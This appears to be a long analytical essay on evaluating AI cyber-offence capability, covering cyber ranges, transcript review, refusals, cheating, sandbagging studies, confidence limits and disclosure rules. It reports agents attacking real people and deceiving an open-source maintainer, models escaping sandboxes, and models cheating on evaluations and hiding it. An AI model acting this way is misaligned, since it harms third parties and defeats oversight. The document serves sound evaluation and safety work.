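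An evaluator could reduce this problem by testing the agent on the same range twice, once undefended and once with a fixed set of automated responses. The undefended score would show what the agent can do to the many organisations that have nobody monitoring their networks at night. The difference between the scores would show how much those responses help. Automated responses are easier to reproduce than human ones, but they will become outdated as real defences improve.

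CyScenarioBench's networks contain monitoring tools that respond to the attacker's actions, and simulated employees whose wariness varies with their role. Irregular acknowledges that no simulation can fully reproduce the people and defences in a real company, and that its measurements of how errors build up over long runs are still coarse. The benchmark doesn't yet fully cover several agents working together. AISI promised in April and May to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has some of the protections AISI planned, but not real-time incident response.

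### When agents reached real people

Making the tests realistic caused a different problem in the summer of 2026. To match an attacker's tools, AISI had given its agents open internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. Both were common practice in frontier testing.

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI compared an old range with a new one, using seven models and 122 runs. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

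Seventeen of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from a single run of GPT-5.6 Sol. Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35 (3%). These rates are poor estimates of how the models usually behave, because most of the actions were part of one sustained line of activity, and agents in later runs found and used accounts and files that an earlier agent had left on the code-hosting site GitHub.

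One agent had left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. If runs can help each other, they aren't independent, so the usual formulas for pass@k and confidence intervals don't apply. Resetting the range between runs doesn't fully reset the test if agents can reach the open internet, because messages posted there can remain.

AISI gives several reasons for the agents' behaviour. The task was hard and the agents were persistent. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made the task seem solvable only by going beyond the intended scope, but some agents went beyond it even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task as intended. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it had thought this unnecessary for models with alignment training.

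A warning in the prompt might not have stopped the agents from attacking. When AISI replayed the scenario for its October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not reduce the attack rate. AISI is still unsure how far the agents in the original runs understood that they were acting in the real world.

CyberScoop points out that the agents in the earlier OpenAI and Anthropic incidents were also trying to solve a challenge. The containment failures differed, however. OpenAI's models escaped their test environment before they reached Hugging Face. In its September assessment, Anthropic blames its own incidents on a misconfiguration that connected its models to the internet during what they had been told was a simulation. AISI had given its agents internet access. A stronger sandbox would have helped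 OpenAI, but it would not have helped AISI unless AISI also turned off that access.

On 28 July, three days after the activity began, AISI's ordinary security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran.

### What changed, and what offline tests may miss

AISI committed to three changes before it would resume its highest-risk evaluations, and AISI reported on 1 October that it had made them:

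- It tightened control over internet access, which evaluators now have to justify instead of receiving by default.
- It added monitoring that follows an evaluation in real time and can flag or block actions outside the task.
- It reassessed how it designs evaluations and their environments, on the assumption that a capable agent may try to exceed its remit.

The last change includes checks that a task is correctly specified and that an agent can solve it by the intended route. Those checks are hard to apply to a range like Zero Energy, which has no planted route. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks push models towards transgressive solutions, so the ranges that best test a frontier model may also be the most likely to produce such solutions. This is a good reason to keep those ranges offline, as Zero Energy was.

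Isolating a test takes more than removing its network connection. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes how the company moved training and evaluation of its frontier models to offline environments, then had its strongest models attack the boundaries. Those agents found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new paths and communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Before reporting that a test was offline, evaluators should therefore try to break out of it with a model at least as capable as the one being tested.

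Offline testing may also understate what an agent can do, because a real attacker has the internet. The Astra models show that being offline isn't always a large handicap. They started from a machine running Kali Linux, which comes with common security tools, made whatever else they needed, and succeeded every time. The published results don't show whether a search engine would have helped GPT-5.6 Sol. Weaker models probably lose more by being offline, because they are less able to write a missing tool or work out what they could have looked up. All models lose access to information published after their training, including details of newly disclosed flaws.

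Evaluators can safely replace some of the information an offline agent lacks by giving it a local copy of public documentation, software packages and recent security advisories, excluding anything about the range itself. Running the same model with and without that copy would show how much the missing information matters. The comparison would be most useful for a model that fails offline, since a model that succeeds offline didn't need the internet.

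People are harder to simulate than machines. Deceiving an employee or a software maintainer can be an easier way into a company than exploiting its machines, and agents in AISI's July runs tried deception without anyone suggesting it. A range with no people in it can't measure how well agents would deceive them. Simulated employees partly solve this problem, but an evaluator has to show that they are about as hard to fool as real ones. Simulations can at least show whether an agent will try. In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

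An offline range also can't connect to the commercial cloud services that most companies use for identity and security, and a homemade imitation may lack both the defences and the weaknesses of the real services. Until evaluators can run realistic copies, an agent's failure on an offline range is weak evidence that it would fail against a company whose systems are mostly in the cloud.

Testing the strongest models without live internet access currently seems worth the loss of realism. They can already complete AISI's hardest range offline, so internet access would add little evidence that they are dangerous and would expose real people to them. Offline testing is harder to justify when a developer wants to use a model's failure to argue that it is safe to release. The developer should then either show that giving the model local copies of tools and information doesn't raise its score, or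 limit the claim to the few attackers who work without the internet.

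## Checking the runs for errors in either direction

An agent may fail a run on a simulated network because it couldn't carry out the attack, or because it refused, ran out of time or had a broken tool. It may succeed only because it found the answer on a website. The score doesn't show which of these happened, so someone has to read the transcript, which records what the model wrote, the commands it ran and the output it received.

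In a case study from October 2025, AISI examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 CTFs ten times. It anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with one letter for each developer. The scores showed no obvious problems. They rose steadily with release date, and the newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

The transcripts showed that model B4 did not engage with the task in about 30% of its attempts. In those runs, 95% of its messages were refusals, and it usually sent them through the tool for submitting flags. It called that tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts.

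How much this lowered B4's score depends on how the refusals were spread across tasks. If B4 had refused three of its ten attempts at every task, its score would have dropped only slightly. A task that it solves in 20% of real attempts would still have a 79% chance of at least one success in seven attempts, compared with 89% in ten. But if it refused all ten attempts at some tasks, those tasks would score zero whatever its ability. AISI's data suggest the second pattern, since B4 ran hardly any code on seven of ten tasks that no model solved. AISI concluded that it couldn't comment on whether B4 could solve tasks that it hadn't attempted.

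### Failures that don't reflect ability

Other models gave up less openly. A1, B2 and B3 made an initial attempt at some tasks, then stopped and either declared the task impossible, asked the user for help or summarised their progress without running anything further. B1, B2 and B3 called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, whereas an agent that follows this scaffold's instructions does so in nearly all of them. Whenever a model called no tool, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the history. AISI also found that two models from developer A had hardly used their reasoning mode, even though it was set to "high".

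Whether such a failure should count against the model depends on how easily someone could remove it. In the elicitation guidelines discussed earlier, METR sorts failures into three groups. "Spurious" failures have an easy fix that works on nearly all tasks, "real" failures have no obvious fix, and "tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint guide from AISI, CAISI, METR and others, lists signs of many of these failures.

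| Problem | What the transcript shows | METR's group |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Apologies, policy warnings or unrelated activity | Spurious |
| Broken tool or environment | "Command not found", lost connections, cut-off output | Spurious |
| Limit set too low by mistake | The run ends in the middle of useful work | Spurious |
| Early stopping | An unchecked answer or a request for help, with most of the budget unspent | Spurious |
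| Excessive checking | Careful work on each step until the tokens run out | Tradeoff |
| Context lost by the scaffold | A summary of earlier work omits something the agent needs later | Tradeoff |
| Context ignored by the model | The information is still in the history, but the agent doesn't use it | Real |
| Technical misunderstanding | Wrong conclusions from accurate output | Real |

METR wants evaluators to correct every spurious failure, even in the final test. They can fix the fault and rerun the task, patch it and continue from that point, or count the run as a success. Counting a refusal as a success is defensible when the score has to support a claim that the model is safe. Evaluators should try to fix real failures on the development tasks, then leave any that remain in the final test uncorrected. They may treat a tradeoff as either a spurious or a real failure.

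METR identifies spurious behaviour by asking whether an attentive person with no special knowledge of the task could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. METR had not tested whether its three groups work in practice, and they overlap. For example, giving up with plenty of budget left is spurious, but abandoning one particular approach too easily is a tradeoff. A developer who wants a low score could classify many failures as tradeoffs instead of spurious. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators therefore record why each run failed, so that an outsider can check the explanation against the transcript. They also treat a noticeable drop in the score after researchers exclude or repeat runs as a warning sign.

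Some runs can't be scored as a pass or a fail. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and data leakage in which human annotators could mark a run as not assessable when a technical fault hid what the agent would have done. Cyber evaluators could use the same label for runs they can't repair, and report how many there were.

### Reading thousands of transcripts

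GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million tokens, so nobody can read every transcript in full. Dubois and colleagues suggest sampling runs likely to reveal a fault. These include runs that hit a limit or a tool error, runs that succeeded in suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also recommend reading some runs of every length and outcome.

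Evaluators can search the rest of the transcripts with scanners, which are programs or language models that look for a given pattern. When Dubois and colleagues found unexpectedly low scores on Cybench, they first searched for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous". This caught a few refusals but missed others, because models refuse in many ways. They then had a language model sort whole transcripts into four categories, from an earnest attempt to a persistent refusal. Reading the whole transcript matters because some models refuse at first and comply later.

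A language model can also miss what a keyword search finds. In AISI's case study, a keyword search found a usage-policy warning in 31% of B5's transcripts. The language-model scan, which covered only some of the tasks and counted individual messages, found almost nothing wrong with B5. AISI recommends checking results by several methods. Its scans cost about £30 for 90 long transcripts, so running one scanner over all 6,390 would have cost roughly £2,100 at most.

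Evaluators need to check scanners too, especially when the behaviour they are looking for is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain a refusal, and a scanner catches 90% of refusals but wrongly flags 5% of the other runs. It will flag 18 refusals and 49 ordinary runs, so nearly three-quarters of its flags will be wrong. It will also miss two refusals, which the evaluator can find only by reading unflagged runs. Dubois and colleagues recommend sampling both flagged and unflagged runs, and having the scanner cite the passage behind each flag, because scanners sometimes report things that aren't there.

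*Transect* (2026) describes software that makes long runs easier to follow by turning a transcript into an outline of the agent's activities, with links back to the original text. Evaluators can adapt it for cyber ranges. An outline written by a language model can contain mistakes, so evaluators need the links to check it against the transcript.

### Successes that don't reflect ability

Giving an agent tools makes a test more realistic but also makes cheating easier. NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that an agent that can run code has many new ways to find unintended solutions. In a single-shot test, a model can repeat an answer from its training data but can't look one up or tamper with the grader.

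CAISI searched its past evaluations for cheating and published the results in December 2025. It distinguishes answers a model learned in training from answers an agent finds during the test, which need different remedies. Cutting off the internet doesn't stop a model from remembering a published solution. Writing a task after the model's training ended rules out memory, but an agent with internet access may still find the solution if someone has since posted it.

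Memorisation is hard to prove. METR suggests looking for long verbatim quotations from a known solution, or for a high score from an agent that doesn't seem to understand the task. Another sign is that the agent writes a working solution on its first attempt at a task that should take several rounds of debugging. METR warns against excluding a task just because the model did unusually well on it, since that would remove real successes too.

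Answers that models find during the test are easier to detect. On Cybench, CAISI found three cases where GPT-5 solved a challenge using a solution from the internet, and one where o3 did. Older and weaker models had the same opportunity, but CAISI caught none of them succeeding this way. In another case, agents found a flag in a configuration file that CAISI had left accessible to them.

An agent can also satisfy the grader without doing the task. CVE-Bench asks agents to exploit a particular known flaw, but its grader checks only for a result, such as a server that no longer responds. Several models produced the result without using the flaw. GPT-4o, for example, took a server offline by overwhelming it with data. That attack might have been useful to a criminal, but it gave no evidence that the model could exploit known flaws, which the test was supposed to measure. The unintended solution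 that Glazunov and Brand removed from their tests inflated scores in a similar way.

Successful cheating was fairly rare in CAISI's logs, but attempts were much more common. Every model tested on Cybench tried to guess a flag at least once, and no guess worked. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's figures for five models from 2026, which tried to cheat in between 7.8% (Claude Mythos Preview) and 14.1% (GPT-5.4) of cyber runs. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) describes these rates as lower bounds, because the language model that looked for cheating may have missed some. AISI found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it tried to cheat.

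Evaluators can't rely on the model to report what it did. When AISI asked, models didn't consistently admit to cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning didn't reliably reveal it either. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of cheating in 40% of cases. AISI therefore reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes a capability result, and it says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results.

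CAISI has also changed its tests so that coding evaluations now run offline, while cyber evaluations let agents install software packages and visit a list of approved sites. It gives its scanners the intended solution to each task, which made them much better at recognising unintended ones. It also rewrote its instructions for CVE-Bench, which had told agents not to look up any additional information about the flaw. That rule was meant to prevent cheating, but it seemed to forbid reading the program's public source code, which human researchers often do, and so could have lowered the scores of models that obeyed it.

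Scanning transcripts can also reveal faults in the benchmark itself. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) lists flaws that scanning can expose, such as a grader that accepts an answer naming every possibility. But a transcript can reveal a loophole only if an agent tried to use it, so finding none in runs from weak models doesn't show that a stronger model won't find one.

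### How to score a run with cheating in it

Finding the cheating doesn't settle what the score should be. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and detected more cheating than from any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. Its estimate of the 50% horizon depended almost entirely on how it treated those runs:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
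|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. This can understate capability, because a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task honestly if the shortcut hadn't been there. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for estimating a time horizon. METR didn't consider any of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

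The better remedy is to close the loophole and run the task again, which replaces the doubtful result with a real one. If there is no time for that, the evaluator can report the score under all three treatments. If all three scores fall on the same side of a danger threshold, the cheating doesn't affect the decision.

Repeating runs can itself introduce an error. Suppose a model succeeds in 30% of runs, and an evaluator who suspects technical faults repeats every failure once but never repeats a success. The reported rate will rise to 51%, because the model gets up to two chances at each task. Publishing only an impressive run out of dozens misleads readers even more. Evaluators can avoid both problems by deciding in advance which faults justify a repeat, applying the rule to successes as well, and reporting every run. METR would let evaluators change a task because of suspicious successes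 only if there is a clear bug or new human attempts show that the task has become easier. Otherwise, a developer could lower its model's score by calling successes flukes.

### Abilities that a model hides

Reading transcripts may not help if the model is sandbagging, since a deliberate mistake can look like an honest one. Researchers study this by training a model to hide an ability they know it has, then asking other people to find or recover it.

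Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a test in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed on purpose, Cedar on many kinds of task and Oak only on CTFs. A blue team of three or four people then had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity.

The blue team classified one model out of five correctly. It flagged all three honest models as sandbaggers and declared Cedar the only one fit for release. The team misread the transcripts because the honest models had odd habits that looked suspicious, while Cedar's mistakes looked like those of a weaker model. Prompts meant to bring out hidden ability helped some honest models more than they helped Cedar.

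The team then had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. For each kind of task, it could fine-tune a model on a single correct demonstration and see whether the score rose. This exposed Cedar, but the team still classified only two models correctly, partly because it ran out of time to try the method on CTFs. Taylor and colleagues later tried it on CTFs, and Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

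Only 13 of those points can be hidden ability, because that was the increase when the red team unlocked Oak. The demonstration must have helped in some other way too. It also raised some honest models' scores, in one case by 10 points on difficult science questions. A rise in score is therefore weak evidence that a model was hiding ability.

An evaluator who needs to bound what a model can do doesn't have to know whether it was concealing an ability or had only struggled with the format. If training on one demonstration adds 35 points, an attacker who can fine-tune the model can get the same gain. But the evaluator does have to check that the demonstration doesn't contain the answers to the test tasks. Training on one game of tic-tac-toe, for example, brought most models close to a perfect score because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

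Whether training recovers a hidden skill also depends on the type of training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained 14-billion-parameter models to hide their skill in biology or programming. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts, failed to recover the skill from their most resistant models, because a model that avoids succeeding leaves nothing to reward. Training on correct demonstrations worked quickly, with biology accuracy rising from 80% to 98% after ten training steps. Hiding was easier on multiple-choice questions than on programming tasks with several separate tests, which is a reason to prefer cyber tasks that give partial credit.

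Evaluators may not have correct demonstrations of the most dangerous tasks. For programming, Jang and colleagues used examples from a smaller model, which restored the hidden skill within about 100 steps. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 study, reports that combining demonstrations with reinforcement learning can reliably recover hidden ability even when the supervisor is weaker than the model. One supervisor was Llama 3.1-8B, which is far smaller than the model under test, according to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb*. However, according to the study's summary on the website of MATS, a research training programme, a model that can distinguish training from deployment can perform well during training and go back to underperforming afterwards.

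Other methods use the model's internals. Adding random noise to a model's weights normally makes it worse, so an improvement suggests that something was suppressing its performance. Tice, Kreer and colleagues proposed this test in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2025), and Jang and colleagues found that it worked on their models too. Probes, which check a model's internal activity for signs of deception, correctly flagged Cedar, but they also raised false alarms, and the blue team didn't trust them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) notes that probes vary from model to model and perform poorly on unfamiliar kinds of deception.

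All of these methods need access to the model's internals or weights. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) notes that anyone with the access its technique requires can already recover hidden ability by fine-tuning. An outside tester who can only send prompts has even less access than the blue team had in its first attempt, when it could examine the models' internal activity. Such a tester can report what a model did but has little basis for ruling out concealment. The developer can help by providing fine-tuning access or by running the training under the tester's supervision.

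These experiments used models that researchers had trained to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues caution that capabilities might be harder to elicit from a model with its own reasons for hiding them. There is less evidence that frontier models deliberately underperform unprompted. Jang and colleagues found that a model rarely did so when told only that it was in training. When 12 frontier models could read about their training in files, a language-model judge classified 18% of responses as deliberate resistance when the models had the least information and 23% when they had the most. The researchers conclude that current models can reason about such strategies but seldom act on them consistently. The 18% rate is too high to dismiss, though the set-up was designed to give models a motive.

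A model that recognises a test might hold back, or it might attack more freely because it believes that nobody will be harmed. METR observed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its evaluation environment, and Dubois and colleagues list words such as "test" and "scenario" as signs of test awareness to search for. They also cite a benchmark whose error messages revealed a folder named "benchmark". Comparing the runs that mention a test with those that don't won't show how recognising it affects performance, since a long, difficult run gives a model more opportunity to suspect a test. Running the same tasks with and without a clue such as the folder name would be more informative.

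Most low scores are more likely to come from refusals or broken tools than from concealment, and those causes are easier to check. Once the evaluator has ruled them out, a score that stays low after training on correct demonstrations is much better evidence of inability than a low score from prompting alone. METR also suggests running the whole evaluation on a model trained to hide a known ability. If the evaluation fails to detect that ability, a low score on another model can't rule out concealment.

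### How much a few runs can show

Even when every transcript is clean, a handful of runs leaves a wide range of possible success rates. Ten failures in ten independent runs, as noted earlier, are consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%. For 12 successes in 12 runs, the lower limit is the rate p at which such a good result would have a 5% chance, so p^12 = 0.05 and p is about 78%. The same reasoning gives limits for mixed results. These are the one-sided 95% limits for several of the range results in the previous sections:

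| Result | Example | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | Earlier Mythos Preview on Cooling Tower | 0% | 26% |
| 1 of 10 | Kimi K3 on The Last Ones | 0.5% | 39% |
| 3 of 10 | GPT-5.5 on The Last Ones | 9% | 61% |
| 6 of 10 | Later Mythos Preview on The Last Ones | 30% | 85% |
| 12 of 12 | GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | 78% | 100% |

Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so a lower and an upper limit together make a 90% interval. Reports that use two-sided 95% intervals will show slightly wider ranges, with an upper limit of 31% for ten failures out of ten.

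The uncertainty matters much more for the failures. Whether GPT-6.2 Astra's true rate is 78% or 100%, it can clearly take over that network. But a model with a true rate of 26%, which could plausibly fail ten times in a row, has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in another ten runs. Ten failures are therefore very weak evidence that an attacker with the same budget would fail.

Correcting for faulty runs widens these ranges. If three of the ten failures were refusals, only seven runs were real attempts, and the upper limit rises from 26% to 35%. If two of the twelve successes came from cheating, the lower limit falls from 78% to 74% when the evaluator discards those runs, or to 56% when the evaluator counts them as failures.

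Adding more tasks tightens the limit on a model's average success rate, but not on its success rate for any one task. Suppose a model fails all ten runs on each of 20 tasks. Those 200 failures rule out an average success rate above 1.5%. But the model could still have a 26% chance on one task and no chance on the rest, for an average of 1.3%. An evaluator who is worried about a particular attack has to repeat that task many times. A hundred failures in a row would lower the upper limit on the model's success rate for that task to 3%.

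The formulas also assume that the runs are independent. If a missing tool makes the task impossible, all ten runs will fail for the same reason, and a hundred runs would produce a limit of 3% unrelated to the model's ability.

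## What a report before release must contain

Readers can calculate limits like these only if the evaluator publishes the number of runs and the outcome of each. European law already pushes developers of the most advanced models to disclose much of this, though mostly to a regulator. Elsewhere, readers depend largely on promises that developers can change.

### What the law requires and what developers promise

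The EU's AI Act is binding, and Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate "systemic risks". The Act is unclear about what this means in practice, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice that sets out one way to comply. The European Commission calls the Code voluntary, but CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says providers have a strong reason to sign it because regulators will presume that those who follow it are obeying the Act. Other providers have to prove their compliance another way. The Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

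*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every signatory to assess risks including large-scale cyberattacks. Its safety and security chapter also requires elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise both under-elicitation and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators. Examples include adapting test-time compute, scaffolds and tools, and fine-tuning the model. Evaluators must at least draw out what the relevant attackers could, and match the tools and scaffolds that users are expected to have. A single-shot test of offensive cyber capability meets neither requirement, because attackers and users can both run code.

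Under the Code, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and engineers to find the bugs and refusals that lower scores. Samwald and colleagues consider 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators must also take part, unless the model is no riskier than one already judged safe or the provider has searched early and found nobody qualified.

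Before release, the provider sends the EU's AI Office a report with all the relevant results and an account of how it elicited and scored them. The report has to include at least five randomly chosen samples, such as complete trajectories, from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If the model refused in 10% of its runs, five random trajectories would contain no refusals 59% of the time.

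The Code doesn't set a minimum number of attempts or tokens. A fixed number would soon be out of date, but without one, two providers can both claim to be state of the art while using very different budgets. AISI's planned minimum informative budgets could help fill this gap.

American requirements are looser. The White House's testing framework is voluntary, and the guidance from CAISI and the International Network is only advice. California and New York have passed laws on frontier AI. The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that developers' own safety frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for the EU's Act.

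Those frameworks can change quickly. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework includes risk tiers for cyber offence, but OpenAI still treats its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation, and in August it announced that it would revise that as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July and provides for regular risk reports and external review. When Anthropic rewrote the policy for version 3.0, GovAI judged it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company wouldn't follow in practice. That may be right, but such revisions mean that anyone relying on a promise about testing has to check which version was in force when the test took place.

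In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's elicitation clause in *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. The paper lists "flexible token constraints" among the practices used in cyber tests. A reader can't tell from that phrase whether a model had two million tokens or 200 million.

### What recent system cards disclose

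Most public detail about tests comes from system cards, the documents that developers publish alongside new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, describes the settings of its cyber tests unevenly:

| Test | Attempts | Budget | Tools and scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Five per flaw, results pooled | Several levels of reasoning effort | Source code and debugging tools |
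| ExploitGym | Not stated | A token cap of unstated size, no time limit | Source and build materials, offline |
| SRE-Bench (reverse engineering) | One and four | Tokens added up over all four runs | Compiled programs without source code |
| Expert-supervised attacks on a browser and an operating system | Not stated | Up to 41 hours for the browser, under 12 for the operating system | Codex, web access and up to 64 helper agents |

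The text of the cyber chapter doesn't state whether agents received a success signal, which safeguards were on, or whether scores were still rising at the token cap, although OpenAI did plot ExploitGym results against output tokens.

On some tests, the missing settings hardly matter. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning effort and solved 99.2% of SRE-Bench in four attempts, so a larger budget could have raised these scores by almost nothing. OpenAI worried more that the ExploitBench score was too high. In one task, the model failed to exploit the assigned flaw and succeeded by recalling a different one that was already public. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended, and Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

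Middling scores are harder to interpret. Astra broke into ten of 22 targets on an internal test of sandboxes and solved 86 of 226 challenges on Irregular's FrontierCyber. Unless the report gives the budgets, readers can't tell whether the remaining failures reflect the limits of the model or of the test. OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations give a lower bound on capability, and that longer runs, fine-tuning or other scaffolds could elicit more.

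These gaps did not weaken OpenAI's main conclusion, since it had already placed Astra at its highest level of cyber capability and a better score could not have moved it higher. The same gaps would be serious in a card that concluded a model fell below a threshold. A developer therefore needs to disclose more about how hard it tried to get a high score when it places its model at a lower level.

In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported that the model was more capable than Opus 4.8 but substantially behind the earlier Mythos 5 at exploiting flaws, based on five capability tests and AISI's work on cyber ranges. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Rankings like these are sound if every model had the same budget and a scaffold that suited it.

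All three cards include ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but readers should check the settings before comparing scores across companies. OpenAI pooled five attempts per flaw, while Lee and Brumley used three when they introduced ExploitBench. A capability that appears in 20% of runs shows up at least once in 49% of three-run sets and 67% of five-run sets. OpenAI had also changed its ExploitBench scoring since its previous card, which raised scores slightly, and it ran an updated ExploitGym that keeps agents offline. On a third benchmark, SEC-bench Pro, it replaced part of the public grader after finding errors that capped scores.

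The biology chapter of the Astra card handles refusals better than the cyber chapter does, because it includes a score adjusted for them. OpenAI published no such adjustment for its cyber tests. On a test of 60 questions about laboratory work, Astra scored 63%, below the 80% that OpenAI uses as a warning level. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, the score rose to 90%. If the model was asked each question once, these percentages imply 38 correct answers and 16 refusals, so leaving out the refusals would give 38 of 44, or 86%. Both adjusted scores are above the warning level.

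Outside testers may also see less than the developer does. AISI told OpenAI that up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing on long simulated cyber trajectories. An outside report should state what the testers could read, because missing reasoning makes it harder to tell a mistake from a deliberate failure.

### The minimum contents

Evaluators should already have most of what a sound report needs in their logs.

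| What to report | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| The attacker whose capability the result should bound | Nobody can judge a budget without knowing whose budget it represents |
| The checkpoint tested, and how it differs from the one for release | A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed a range that the earlier one never did |
| Which safeguards were on | A test of Fable 5 was largely a test of the older model that handled its cyber requests |
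| Tools, network access and the output the agent saw | Without execution, the success rate of He and colleagues' system on Cybench fell from 59% to under 18% |
| The scaffold and its version, with results from a second one | At one stage of ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 reached 13 flaws in a minimal scaffold and 20 in Codex |
| Runs per task, and successes on each task | An average success rate doesn't show how much retries would add |
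| Resubmissions allowed, and any success signal | Resubmission without a signal added 5 to 13 points on the benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues tested |
| Caps on tokens, turns, time and money, how the evaluator counts tokens, and how many runs hit each cap | A run that hits a cap might have succeeded with more |
| The capability curve, with the number of new successes in the last doubling | Without it, readers can't tell whether the score had stopped rising |
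| Elicitation methods tried, including those that failed, and the hours spent | A low score means more after a month of work than after an afternoon |
| Refusals, tool faults and cheating, with the score under each treatment | METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11 to over 270 hours depending on how it counted cheating |
| Confidence limits | Ten failures in ten runs are consistent with a 26% success rate |
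| What the tasks leave out, such as defenders, staff and cloud services | Each omission can push the score up or down |
| The cost of each run | An attacker's limit is usually money, and the price of tokens changes |
| The threshold, the safety margin and the events that will trigger a retest | The conclusion may no longer hold after one of those events |

A single data file with one row per run can supply about half of the required information. If each row gives the task, scaffold, tokens used at first success, total tokens, cost and reason for stopping, readers can calculate pass@k, the capability curve and the cost per success. The tasks can be listed by number, so the file needn't reveal what they were.

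A developer that concludes a model is above the threshold can report much less, as long as it shows that the successes were genuine.

### Judging an invented report

Suppose a developer's policy calls for extra safeguards once a model can solve 20% of a private set of 60 CTFs. Its evaluators run a new model once on each task, in a basic scaffold, with a cap of 2 million tokens. The model solves three tasks, or 5%, and the developer announces that the model is far below the threshold. These figures are invented.

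If the transcripts show no cheating, the report shows that the model can solve those three tasks. It also shows that the model would probably solve fewer than about 12% of similar tasks in this set-up, which is the one-sided 95% upper limit for three successes in 60. These results would be enough if attackers had only this scaffold, this budget and one attempt.

A 5% score at 2 million tokens doesn't support the claim that the model is below the threshold for anyone better equipped. AISI's hypothetical model also scores 5% at 2 million tokens, but it reaches 30% at 50 million. With ten attempts per task, the model could solve anywhere from 5% to 40% of the tasks, depending on how its chances of success vary across them. The basic scaffold may lower the score by a little or a lot. If 20 of the 57 failures were refusals, the model succeeded in 7.5% of its real attempts.

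The report also does not show that any particular task is beyond the model's ability, because one failure in one run is consistent with a success rate of up to 95% on that task.

A high score in the same weak set-up would have been much more informative. If the model had solved 24 of the 60 tasks, or 40%, the lower limit would be about 29%. The developer could have applied the safeguards without further tests, because a better set-up was very unlikely to make the model less dangerous.

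To find out why the runs failed, the evaluators should start by reading the 57 failed transcripts, which takes little effort. If most of the runs ended at the cap, the most likely problem is that the budget was too small. If most ended in refusals or broken tool calls, the evaluators should fix those faults first, because a bigger budget would mostly produce more of the same failures.

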